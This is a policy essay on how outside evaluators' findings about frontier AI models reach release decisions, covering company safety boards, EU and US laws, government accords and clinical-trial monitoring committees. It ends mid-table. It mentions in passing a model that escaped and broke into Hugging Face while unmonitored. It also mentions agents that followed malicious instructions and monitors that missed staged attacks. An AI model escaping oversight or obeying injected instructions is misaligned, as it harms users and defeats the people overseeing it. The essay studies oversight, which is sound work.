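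In the first version of the framework, OpenAI (2023) promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit its evaluations, though the company and its board of directors controlled how often. It also promised that leadership would consult the board when appointing the Safety Advisory Group, and that the board would receive documents without having to ask for them. The 2025 version contains none of these three promises. The last matters most for an unfavourable finding, because directors who do not know a report exists cannot ask for it.

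### The rewriting of OpenAI's framework

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it attributed its new safeguards to its models' break-in at Hugging Face and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. The 2025 framework had anticipated an update before any model reached that threshold, but according to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, two weeks after announcing the rewrite.

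eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning while it strengthened its safeguards. eWeek credited the pause to the company and not to any committee, so outsiders can't tell whether the Safety Advisory Group or the directors had asked for it. At the end of September, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still working on a framework for the safety documents it wants before any large training run continues. The 2025 rules on who decides apply until a new version replaces them.

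One of OpenAI's emergency measures would make a good model for release decisions. According to eWeek, if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is a false alarm, OpenAI halts the process that set it off. (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) instead describes the 30 minutes as the target for raising an alert.) Release decisions lack this default of stopping until someone shows that it is safe to go on. After an unfavourable finding from an evaluator, the launch goes ahead unless someone with enough power decides to stop it.

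A board that meets only before launches would probably not have discussed the model that escaped. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on that model, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

It is also unclear who now prepares the evidence for the Safety Advisory Group. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this. The 2023 framework had made that team responsible for running the evaluations and sending a monthly report to the group, the leadership and the board. If its work has moved to several other teams, an evaluator needs to know which of them will pass on a finding.

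The people who want to launch will have a large part in writing the new framework. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes, but leadership decides whether to adopt them. A veto tied to a risk threshold offers little protection if the chief executive can raise the threshold, so changes to the rules a release board applies should also require the board's approval.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

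Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer made release decisions. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision and any outside feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. An unfavourable finding would have reached people outside management, but only after the two executives had decided.

The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect some of its directors, eventually a majority. They cannot hold back a release directly and would have to work through the directors, who can replace the chief executive. The trustees choose their own successors, which protects them from management. But when Anthropic described the trust in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change its rules without the trustees' consent.

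Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 left it to internal bodies, such as the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council, to approve the response when a model neared a dangerous level of ability. Senior employees led both councils. Internal bodies can have real influence. An earlier DeepMind committee played a key part in the release of AlphaFold, the company's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, according to *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023).

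For outside evaluation, both companies' 2026 policies use the same phrase, "as appropriate", as GovAI notes. The companies decide what is appropriate.

| Body | Who appoints it | Power over a release | Place of outside findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI | The chief executive or a delegate | Advice | Reviews an outside opinion if it has asked for one |
| Safety and Security Committee, OpenAI Foundation | The foundation's board | Can delay or halt | Can demand reports, but the 2025 framework does not require it to consider outside findings |
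| Long-Term Benefit Trust, Anthropic | The existing trustees | Indirect, by electing directors | The 2025 policy gave it any outside feedback before release |
| Safety councils, Google DeepMind | The company | Approve the response to dangerous abilities | Outside tests "as appropriate" |

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve developers. Only OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored above 25% for having a board committee responsible for AI risk, and both scored 90%. The scores measure only what a company has written down, so a committee can score well without ever refusing a release.

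### Five kinds of release board

The weakest release board can only advise. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had an advisory ethics board until 2022, when the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting it first. Nine of its eleven members resigned, as Schuett and colleagues recount. Resigning in public was the strongest sanction they had, and using it effectively ended the board. An advisory board whose members can be removed at will by the chief executive can still give useful advice, but it offers little protection if the chief executive does not want that advice.

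Giving a release board the right to written replies would be a modest improvement. The decision-maker would have to answer each serious finding before release, stating what the company had changed or why it disagreed. Meta accepts a similar duty to its Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews content decisions on Facebook and Instagram, and must respond to that board's policy recommendations within 60 days. A company could still dismiss the release board's members or send a vague reply. But a named executive would have signed the reply, and a vague one would look bad after an accident. If the replies were public, readers would also notice when one was missing.

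A board with the power to delay can hold a launch for a limited time, say 14 days, while someone investigates a finding. This suits findings that arrive late and may turn out to be wrong. It also gives the developer a reason to let evaluators in early, since a problem found early disrupts a launch less than one found the day before. The developer should not be able to replace board members during a delay they have ordered. The developer could also get around the board by calling the launch a "preview" or by giving the model only to its own staff, so the board's rules would have to define "release" broadly.

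A company can make delays less disruptive by planning for them. In spring 2024, OpenAI's safety testers knew they would have little time to test GPT-4o. An OpenAI representative told the Sun Journal, a Maine newspaper, that executives had agreed in April to launch an earlier version, which the team had already tested, if the tests turned up anything alarming. A board is more likely to delay a model when the company can launch a slightly worse one instead of nothing.

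A veto can block a release indefinitely, but its strength depends on the position of the people who hold it. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. That dispute was not about a particular release, but a committee that vetoed a valuable product could face the same pressure from staff and investors. To withstand it, the committee would need public support or a legal duty it could cite.

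The strongest design leaves the decision to an outside board. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions on individual pieces of content. A separate trust funds it, and Meta cannot dismiss its members. Meta can still bypass the board by changing the underlying policy, as it did in January 2025 when it loosened its rules on hate speech. The board later criticised the changes as hasty. An outside board for foundation models would also depend on the developer for information, and it might refuse releases too often because it would be blamed for a disaster but lose nothing from a delay. Schuett and colleagues add that with any strong board, other teams may assess risks less thoroughly because they expect the board to catch what they miss.

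### The GPT-4 test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint safety board to review AI systems before release, but in 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India through its search engine, Bing, reportedly without the board's clearance. Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet summarising an investigation by The New Yorker, reports that OpenAI had advised against the test. Microsoft first told The New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4, and later confirmed that they had.

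The use of GPT-4 is well established, but the claim that the safety board had not cleared it rests on The New Yorker's reporting and on testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, told the court in 2026 that Microsoft had deployed the model before the board had evaluated it, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Campbell did not think the model posed a huge risk, but wanted the company to set strong precedents while the stakes were low.

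It is less clear who at OpenAI knew. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI advised against the test, but that nobody told its leadership about the deployment at the time. Both could be true if the advice came from more junior staff. Tasha McCauley, then a director, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

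Microsoft was supposed to get the board's approval, but it could evidently run the model without it. A technical lock would have been safer, such as a key that the board releases only after its review. Where a partner has its own copy of a model, the contract could make the partner's access to the next model depend on clearance for the current one. Directors should also get an automatic notice when a model first reaches users outside the company, so that they don't have to learn of it by chance.

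### Whether evaluators should decide

Giving the evaluator itself a veto would remove most of the steps between a finding and a decision. It would also make an unfavourable report much more damaging to the developer, which would then have more reason to choose lenient evaluators, narrow their access or dispute every sentence. An evaluator that only reports therefore has less to lose by being candid.

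Evaluators are also not obviously the right people to decide whether to release a model. A model that finds software flaws can help both defenders and attackers, and someone has to weigh the benefits against the harms. METR's tests can't determine whether a 1% risk of something terrible justifies delaying a useful tool for hospitals by two months.

The argument against separation is that candid reports achieve little if no decision depends on them. Aswad (2026) asks in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluation will create meaningful oversight. Better access and fewer redactions would not be enough if executives could read a damning report and still launch on schedule. Separation can also leave neither body responsible for stopping a release, because the evaluator assumes the board will stop anything really dangerous and the board is reassured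 that the evaluator never told it to stop.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the two effects trade off. Suppose ten dangerous models come up for release over several years. If an unfavourable report automatically blocks a release, evaluators face intense pressure and report candidly on only five of the models, all of which are blocked. If their reports don't automatically block releases, evaluators might be candid about nine. Executives who act on one in five of those reports would stop fewer than two releases, while a separate board that acts on three in five would stop more than five. With these figures, separating evaluation from the release decision stops more dangerous models only if the deciding body acts on more than about 56% of candid reports.

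The best arrangement is probably to keep the evaluator out of the release decision but block the launch until the board has replied in writing to any finding the evaluator marks as serious. The board would decide what the reply says. The evaluator could misuse this power by marking everything as serious, so the board should be able to dismiss a weak finding quickly, with a short public reason.

### Keeping access staff apart from the launch

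The employees who handle evaluators' requests control much of what evaluators see. If those employees answer to the executive responsible for the launch, they have to weigh every request against the launch date. Suppose an evaluator asks for monitoring logs eight days before release. The only engineer who can export them is busy fixing a bug, so the manager asks the evaluator to wait until next week. Delays like this can be reasonable, but the evaluator still doesn't get the logs until after the launch.

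The same executive could also be deciding on the evaluator's access for next month while objecting to this month's draft, and the evaluator would connect the two even if no one made a threat.

Access staff should therefore report to someone who loses nothing if a release is delayed, preferably a committee of directors that also approves their pay and dismissal. Heads of internal audit at listed companies often report to the directors' audit committee in a similar way. Most AI developers would have to create such an arrangement from scratch. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal audit, and Microsoft scored highest, at 50%.

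People outside the launch team may have less influence over busy engineers, so they would need the authority to set a deadline, perhaps two working days, after which an unanswered request goes to the committee. GovAI wants developers to give evaluators a specific reason for every refusal, and the committee could use a log of those reasons to see whether refusals become more common as a launch approaches. Launch staff should still hear about findings early, since they are often the people who can fix the problem, but they should not decide what the evaluator gets to see.

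### Data monitoring committees in clinical trials

For decades, medicine has used data monitoring committees to watch for danger in clinical trials while leaving decisions to someone else. A committee is a small group of outside experts, usually doctors and at least one statistician, who review a trial's results while it is still running. In a typical large drug trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug, and the sponsor (the company or agency responsible for the trial) does not see the results for each group. A separate statistician prepares those results for the committee. The sponsor may attend an open session about matters such as recruitment, but leaves before the committee compares the groups.

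A clinical trial's monitoring committee usually only recommends stopping, and the sponsor decides. In 2006 Pfizer was testing torcetrapib, a heart drug it had spent about $800 million on, in about 15,000 patients. The monitoring committee found that 82 patients taking the drug had died, compared with 51 in the other group. If the drug had made no difference, a gap at least that large in either direction would have occurred less than 1% of the time, the limit the trial's designers had set in advance. The committee recommended stopping, and Pfizer almost immediately ended the trial and gave up on the drug, two days after its chief executive had praised it to analysts.

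Pfizer's committee had no more formal power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. But advice can work nearly as well as a veto when ignoring it is risky enough, and a sponsor that ignored such a committee could expect patients to sue, doctors to withdraw from the trial, and regulators and ethics committees to step in.

Several rules shield the members from the sponsor. They cannot be its employees or hold a significant financial stake in it, and a charter written before the results arrive sets out what they will look at and when. The sponsor often chooses and pays them, as a developer does with many evaluators. Unlike a developer, though, the sponsor does not know the interim results, so it cannot replace a member because those results look bad.

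Some committees can also take concerns to someone other than the sponsor. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine was 79% effective in a trial conducted mainly in the United States. The monitoring committee, which a US government institute had convened, told both the company and the institute that it was worried the figures included outdated information. The institute published that concern within a day of the announcement, and AstraZeneca soon revised the figure to 76%. A release board could have a similar right to correct a developer's public account of its findings.

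Setting limits in advance is the practice developers could copy most easily. Before testing starts, a board might decide to hold a release if the company's monitor misses more than 10 of 100 staged attacks. If the monitor then misses 14, executives who want to release would have to argue openly for breaking their own rule, which is harder than arguing that 14 misses are acceptable when no limit was set.

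A release board needs to set its limits for holding a model with care, because a board that looks at many results will see some bad ones by chance. If a safe model takes 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A board that held every model with a single bad result would therefore hold most of the safe ones. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.25% per test would lower the chance of at least one false alarm to about 5%, but would also make real dangers easier to miss. Statisticians who check a trial's results repeatedly face the same problem, and they set stricter limits for early checks. A release board could instead respond to a first bad result by delaying the release briefly and repeating the test.

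Pfizer's committee could compare deaths in two groups that differed only by chance and the drug, but a release board has no comparison group for a catastrophe that has not happened. Much of its evidence consists of arguments about what a model might do. A developer also cannot be kept unaware of how its own model behaves, because its staff may have used it for weeks. It will often see problems coming before the board does, which could give it time to appoint more agreeable members.

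A drug sponsor that overrules its committee still needs a regulator's approval to sell the drug. Few governments can similarly block the release of a foundation model, so a developer that ignores its release board may not need anyone else's approval.

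## Laws and government agreements on outside evaluation

A law could take four choices away from a developer: whether to admit an outside evaluator, who that evaluator is, whether to send the findings to a public authority, and whether to release the model if that authority objects. No law yet takes away all four for every major model. The European Union comes closest. American states require little more than disclosure, and other governments have mostly obtained promises.

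### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them for systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. Its preamble allows them to use their own staff or outsiders. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which describes one accepted way of complying with the Act, is stricter. Companies that signed its safety chapter agreed to have independent outsiders evaluate their models in addition to testing them internally.

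Signing the code is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sees a strong incentive to sign because regulators assume that a company that follows the code complies with the Act. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, has to prove its compliance another way and could try to do so with internal tests alone.

The code excuses a signatory from outside evaluation if its new model is about as safe as a suitable earlier model, or safer. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on quick benchmarks, and the developer must not know of any difference between them that would add much risk. This exemption will mostly cover minor models, since a company's new flagship usually outscores the last one.

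The code also excuses a developer that searched for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and failed to appoint one. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This exception could reward a company for offering bad terms. Suppose a developer insists on a publication veto, and the only two groups qualified to test for loss of control refuse. The developer could still qualify, because nothing in the exception rules out a failure caused by its own contract. It would have to justify itself to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, which could at least ask the two groups why they refused.

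The developer picks the evaluator and explains its choice to the AI Office. The first draft of the code would have included the AI Office among the testers, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The final clause on outside evaluation mentions only independent evaluators, who may not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management. The clause doesn't say how much revenue counts as financial dependence, so it is unclear whether a consultancy that earns a tenth of its revenue from one developer would qualify.

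### What "appropriate" access leaves open

Under the code, evaluators should get adequate access, information, time and computing power. This can include access to chains of thought, internal signals and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, but only "as appropriate", and the developer is the first to judge what that means. The glossary's definition of "appropriate" doesn't settle the question, since it covers best practice and anything beyond it.

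The code is more specific about time, giving at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods. Britain's AISI had only three business days with Claude Opus 4.6, although Anthropic had signed the code. This suggests that practice can fall far short of what the code considers enough time, but it does not prove a breach, because the 20 days are only an example and Anthropic may have relied on other evaluators to meet its commitment.

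A less noticed clause forbids developers to store or analyse evaluators' test inputs and outputs without the evaluators' express permission. Otherwise a developer could learn the tests and train its next model to pass them. The clause also makes security harder, because a developer that wants to log every request to a model without safeguards now needs the evaluator's consent.

### What the AI Office sees and can do

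By the time a model goes on sale in the EU, a signatory must give the AI Office a report on it, redacted only where national security law requires. The report must include the relevant test results, at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and an account of how outsiders' input affected the decision to proceed. Evaluators may tell the AI Office directly what access they had, instead of leaving that to the developer. The public gets at most a summary, from which the company may remove sensitive commercial information.

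An official with the full report could compare it with what the company told the public, a check on redactions that most of the 2025 and 2026 agreements lack. However, the developer has to attach the evaluators' own reports only as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow, so a restrictive contract might keep a critical report from the AI Office too.

Another weakness is that developers may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers them to be acting in good faith. The interim report must explain how outsiders influenced the release decision, but it need not include their reports or the test results. The AI Office could therefore have only the developer's account of a critical evaluation for the first three weeks after a launch.

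The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and access to a model, and can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Experts appointed by the Commission would receive the top grade on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale of independence.

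These powers are strong but apply mostly after a model is released. A developer needs no approval beforehand, and under the code it decides whether the risks are acceptable. The Commission can evaluate a model only if the developer's documents leave doubt about compliance or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk. A recall would also have little effect on a model whose weights thousands of people had already downloaded.

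EU law has stricter audit rules for large online platforms, including social media, than for foundation models. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year, but lets them choose the auditor. The fee cannot depend on the result, and a firm cannot audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years.

### California and New York

Neither of the two main American state laws requires developers to give outside evaluators access. California's SB 53 covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing those risks, though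 they may lawfully report that none did.

A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the rule covers. A company that promises outside testing in its framework therefore takes on a legal duty it could avoid by promising nothing, so a cautious legal department might prefer vague wording.

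The developer can redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why. Normally every three months, it also sends California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of the risk from using its models internally. The act does not let any official block a release.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have required a yearly outside audit. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required the same from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill.

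New York's RAISE Act lost its strongest provision in a similar way. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law, and the amended text drops the ban. When the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, large developers will have to describe how they use outside assessors, but they will not have to use any. The act also creates an oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

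SB 27, a bill Senator Josh Becker introduced in California on 8 December 2026, would require independent checks on some of what the largest developers report. These companies would publish what their models can do and how they divide their computing power, so that the state could enforce a cap on the share used for AI research. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out that independent verification would start only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and that the regulator could not audit the companies in the meantime. They support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors.

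### Licensing private verifiers

A state could also license private verification bodies. SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in California in 2025, would have had the attorney general designate them. Developers who voluntarily submitted a model for certification could have gained some protection against lawsuits over harm the model caused. In May 2025, the state Senate's appropriations committee held the bill back.

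Under a licensing system, legislators don't have to write technical tests, and private verifiers can change their methods faster than a legislature can amend a law. But if developers choose among licensed verifiers and a certificate protects them in court, the most lenient verifier will get the most business. The licensing authority would have to identify lenient verifiers and withdraw their licences, which requires nearly as much expertise as doing the evaluations.

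Official recognition can create demand for an outside evaluation regardless of its quality, as credit ratings show. In 1975, US regulators began to let brokers hold less capital against bonds that recognised agencies rated highly. Issuers then needed a rating for legal reasons, even if investors learned little from it. In 2010, after the financial crisis, Congress told regulators to stop relying on ratings in their rules. Similarly, AI developers would buy a certificate that protected them from lawsuits even if nobody believed it.

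In a policy framework published in June 2026, Anthropic proposed a system to rate evaluators and assign them to developers, The Decoder reported. The aim was to keep developers from shopping for lenient evaluators. Each covered developer would have to hire at least one evaluator with which it had no financial ties. A fee is itself a financial tie, so the proposal would work best if an agency or a common fund paid the evaluators.

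### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, companies should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment.
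2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems found.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and ensures that the company acts on them.

The fourth layer would be an improvement at some companies. OpenAI's 2025 framework did not guarantee that directors would see an outsider's findings, whereas a committee that followed the accord would receive them routinely. The third layer is weaker than it looks, because each company can pick its own auditor and the accord provides no way to stop a release. The auditor also examines only the controls, so a company could comply without letting an outsider test a model.

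The accord creates no new legal requirements, although the signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." This approach fits Trump's June 2026 executive order, which aimed to promote innovation and reduce burdensome regulation, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026).

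Anthropic's Dario Amodei has written that the accord advocates steps similar to embedded evaluation. That reading is generous, since a yearly visit from an audit firm would satisfy the third layer. A signed public promise does have some value, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it might have a case against a company that falsely claimed to have commissioned an outside audit.

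### The Paris Call

On 9 November, governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists as signatories nine countries, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The United States, Google and Meta are not on the list.

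Developers promise to support testing by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and, later in the same sentence, "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Companies that already allow outside testing can therefore continue as before, and a company that allows none could argue that this is its existing practice.

A firmer passage commits the signatories to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, with independent third-party evaluation. This commitment has no effect in a country without such standards. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. These measures could prove more useful than the promise about testing, because readers could compare evaluators and see which developers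 had little to contribute. Developers also promised a way to shut down their models, even during training or internal use, but left themselves to decide whether to use it.

The French group CeSIA said the Paris Call was too weak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). In September, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had asked for mandatory testing of frontier models and raised the possibility of an international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The Paris Call's wording may be softer because companies were to sign it alongside governments.

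### State testers admitted by consent

AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, have tested companies' unreleased models mainly by agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the American institute's first such agreements in August 2024, covering access to major new models before and after release. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They published their reports about four weeks after the Claude model's launch and two weeks after o1's.

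These institutes pay their own staff and choose who does the work, so they avoid two of the problems that private evaluators have, but they still depend on developers for access to future models. In the earlier illustration of softened reports, future access may matter even more to a state institute than to METR, because ministers judge the institute partly by whether it sees new models early. A developer unhappy with a report could offer three days with its next model instead of ten, and the institute would have no legal remedy under a voluntary agreement.

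Governments also put pressure on evaluators. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. On the same day, the government announced a partnership with Anthropic on using AI in public services. That July it signed a memorandum with OpenAI that covered possible investment in British data centres, the use of AI in government and the sharing of technical information with AISI. If the institute found problems with an OpenAI model, it would be reporting them to a government that hoped for investment from OpenAI.

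The US government removed "Safety" from the American institute's name in June 2025. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained at the time of censorship and regulation under the guise of national security. The institute's new tasks included guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. A few months later it reported that AI agents built on the Chinese developer DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on American models. Lutnick presented the work as a comparison of American and "adversary" AI. The finding may well be correct, but the institute would have found the opposite result much harder to publish.

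A legal right of access would protect a government testing body from pressure by the developer, but not from pressure by its own minister. Testing jointly with another government helps with ministerial pressure, because the two governments will not always want the same result.

| Instrument | Must the developer admit an outsider? | Who picks the outsider? | Who receives the findings? | Can a public authority stop the release? |
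|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code and AI Act | Signatories must, with two exceptions | The developer, though the Commission can appoint its own experts | The AI Office, and the public in summary | The Commission can restrict or recall a model |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No | The developer, if it wants one | The public, with redactions | No |
| White House Accord | Only by promise | The accord leaves it to the developer | A committee of the board | No |
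| Paris Call | "Where appropriate" | The text leaves this open | The public, for non-sensitive findings | No |
| Agreements with AISI and CAISI | Only by agreement | The government chooses its staff | The government and the developer | No |

### Amodei's proposal

In June 2026, Amodei called for binding regulation that would require frontier models to undergo rigorous testing and auditing, as cars, aircraft and drugs do. Authorities would block or reverse the release of models that fell short, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation with five parts. Three would require developers to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators. The other two would prevent AI development from becoming fully autonomous and control how fast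 the most advanced models improve.

The government could block risky training before there was a finished model to release. This would address METR's earlier complaint that tests before launch come too late for some dangers. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely.

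SB 27 contains a similar wait, which would delay one internal use of a new model but not its launch, because the company could still test the model and sell it to customers in the meantime. For a company that produced a much stronger model every six months, the wait would take up a third to a half of each cycle. Sixty days would give evaluators a predictable period of about 43 working days, twice the time described as appropriate for most evaluations in the EU code. Evaluators would still need someone with the power to extend the wait if they found something serious on day 55.

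Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan regulatory capture, meaning that Anthropic wanted rules that suited itself. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, also emphasised that Amodei was asking the government to impose his own proposals on every frontier company, and described an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic.

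The objection has some merit. Anthropic already has evaluators from METR and Accenture, so it could comply with a mandate more easily than a rival starting from nothing. Accenture could also sell evaluations to other companies covered by the law, and Anthropic is investing in its partnership with Accenture. Fixed costs take up a larger share of a small developer's revenue. If embedded evaluation cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.04% of revenue for a company that earned $50 billion and 4% for one that earned $500 million.

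But parts of the plan would hurt Anthropic. The wait and the power to block training would most restrict the companies with the strongest models. Under Anthropic's June framework, hiring Accenture alone would not be enough, because at least one evaluator would need to be free of financial ties to the company. Congress could deal with the cost to small companies by setting a high threshold. Sacks's objection is a good reason to keep Anthropic away from the details that decide who benefits, especially the rules on who qualifies as an evaluator and who assigns evaluators, but a much weaker reason to leave every developer in charge of its own evaluators, since that suits incumbents at least as well.

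The power to block can also weaken in practice if a regulator delegates its work to the companies it oversees. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares Anthropic's June framework to the testing regime of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. That agency let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months, killing 346 people. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of responding employees who did such work for the regulator perceived undue pressure. An AI agency with too few specialists would be tempted to delegate in the same way.

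### Weak methods and box-ticking

Other critics worry more about what a mandate would require than about who would gain from it. The Institute for Security and Technology raised this concern about OpenAI's proposal for federal rules, published eight days before Anthropic's. The proposal gave far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on measurement methods, thresholds or the institutions that would do the assessing. Everything else depends on these, and most do not yet exist. If a law required evaluations next year, evaluators would have to use today's methods, and a developer could cite a pass as proof that it had done its duty.

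Numbers in a statute can also go out of date. SB 27's wait and cap apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Lifland and colleagues warn that better algorithms may already let a new model below that threshold outperform the older, larger models that a company could use after the wait, so companies could do their research with exempt models. SB 53's threshold is ten times higher, which makes it more vulnerable to the same progress. The EU code avoids this problem for test methods by referring to the "state of the art", which changes as the field advances. However, nobody can be sure in advance what the code requires, and the developer can argue over how to interpret it.

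New York City's law on hiring software has led to few published audits. Since July 2023, employers that use automated tools to screen candidates have had to commission a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and publish a summary. In 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so the researchers could not tell how many of the rest had broken it. Enforcement was also weak. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but in 2025 the state comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

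A developer under a badly written AI law could classify its new model as a minor update, or commission a short report from a friendly firm every year. Legislators can make that harder by writing into law the parts that don't depend on the science, such as which evaluators get access, who pays them, how long they have and who sees the full report. A specialist body could set the tests and revise them every year. Evaluators would also need freedom to examine things outside the official tests. For example, METR criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report partly for its weak staff survey, and legislators would be unlikely to cover survey design in a statute.

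## One unfavourable finding under four designs

In this invented case, a developer plans to launch a model in ten days. An outside evaluator has just sent the model 200 requests for help with making a biological weapon, and an expert has judged that 8 of the answers (4%) gave dangerous help. The developer's policy is not to release a model that gives such help more than 3% of the time.

Eight in 200 is 4%, which is over the limit, but another 200 runs would probably give a slightly different number. The 95% Wilson interval for the true rate runs from about 2.0% to 7.7%. Even if the true rate were exactly 3%, about a quarter of tests this size would produce eight or more dangerous answers. The developer and the evaluator could therefore honestly disagree about whether the model is within the limit.

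### What a 3% limit means

The policy doesn't specify how sure anyone has to be. If the developer must show that the rate is below 3% before launching, the whole interval has to lie below 3%, so the model can give dangerous help at most once in 200 runs. If someone who wants to stop the launch must show that the rate is above 3%, they need at least 11 dangerous answers. Any result from 2 to 10 is inconclusive. With eight dangerous answers, the choice between these rules decides whether the model launches, so the developer should choose before testing starts.

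The result also depends on how the evaluator grades the answers. Two of the eight might be borderline because they contain little that a textbook doesn't. Without them the count is 6 in 200, or exactly 3%, which is no longer over the limit. An evaluator that wanted to please the developer could therefore exclude them without fabricating anything. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own criteria instead of just validating the company's. That would keep the developer from redefining "dangerous", but the evaluator should still write down its criteria before reading the answers.

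### How many runs would settle it

The number of new runs needed depends mostly on how far the true rate r is from the limit L. For an 80% chance that the new 95% interval lies entirely on one side of the limit, it is roughly

n = [(1.96 × √(L(1 − L)) + 0.84 × √(r(1 − r))) ÷ (r − L)]².

With L = 0.03 and r = 0.04, the top of the fraction is about 0.5 and the bottom is 0.01, so n is about 2,500. Because the formula squares the fraction, halving the distance between r and the limit L roughly quadruples n.

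| True rate | New runs needed | Time at 250 runs a day |
|---|---|---|
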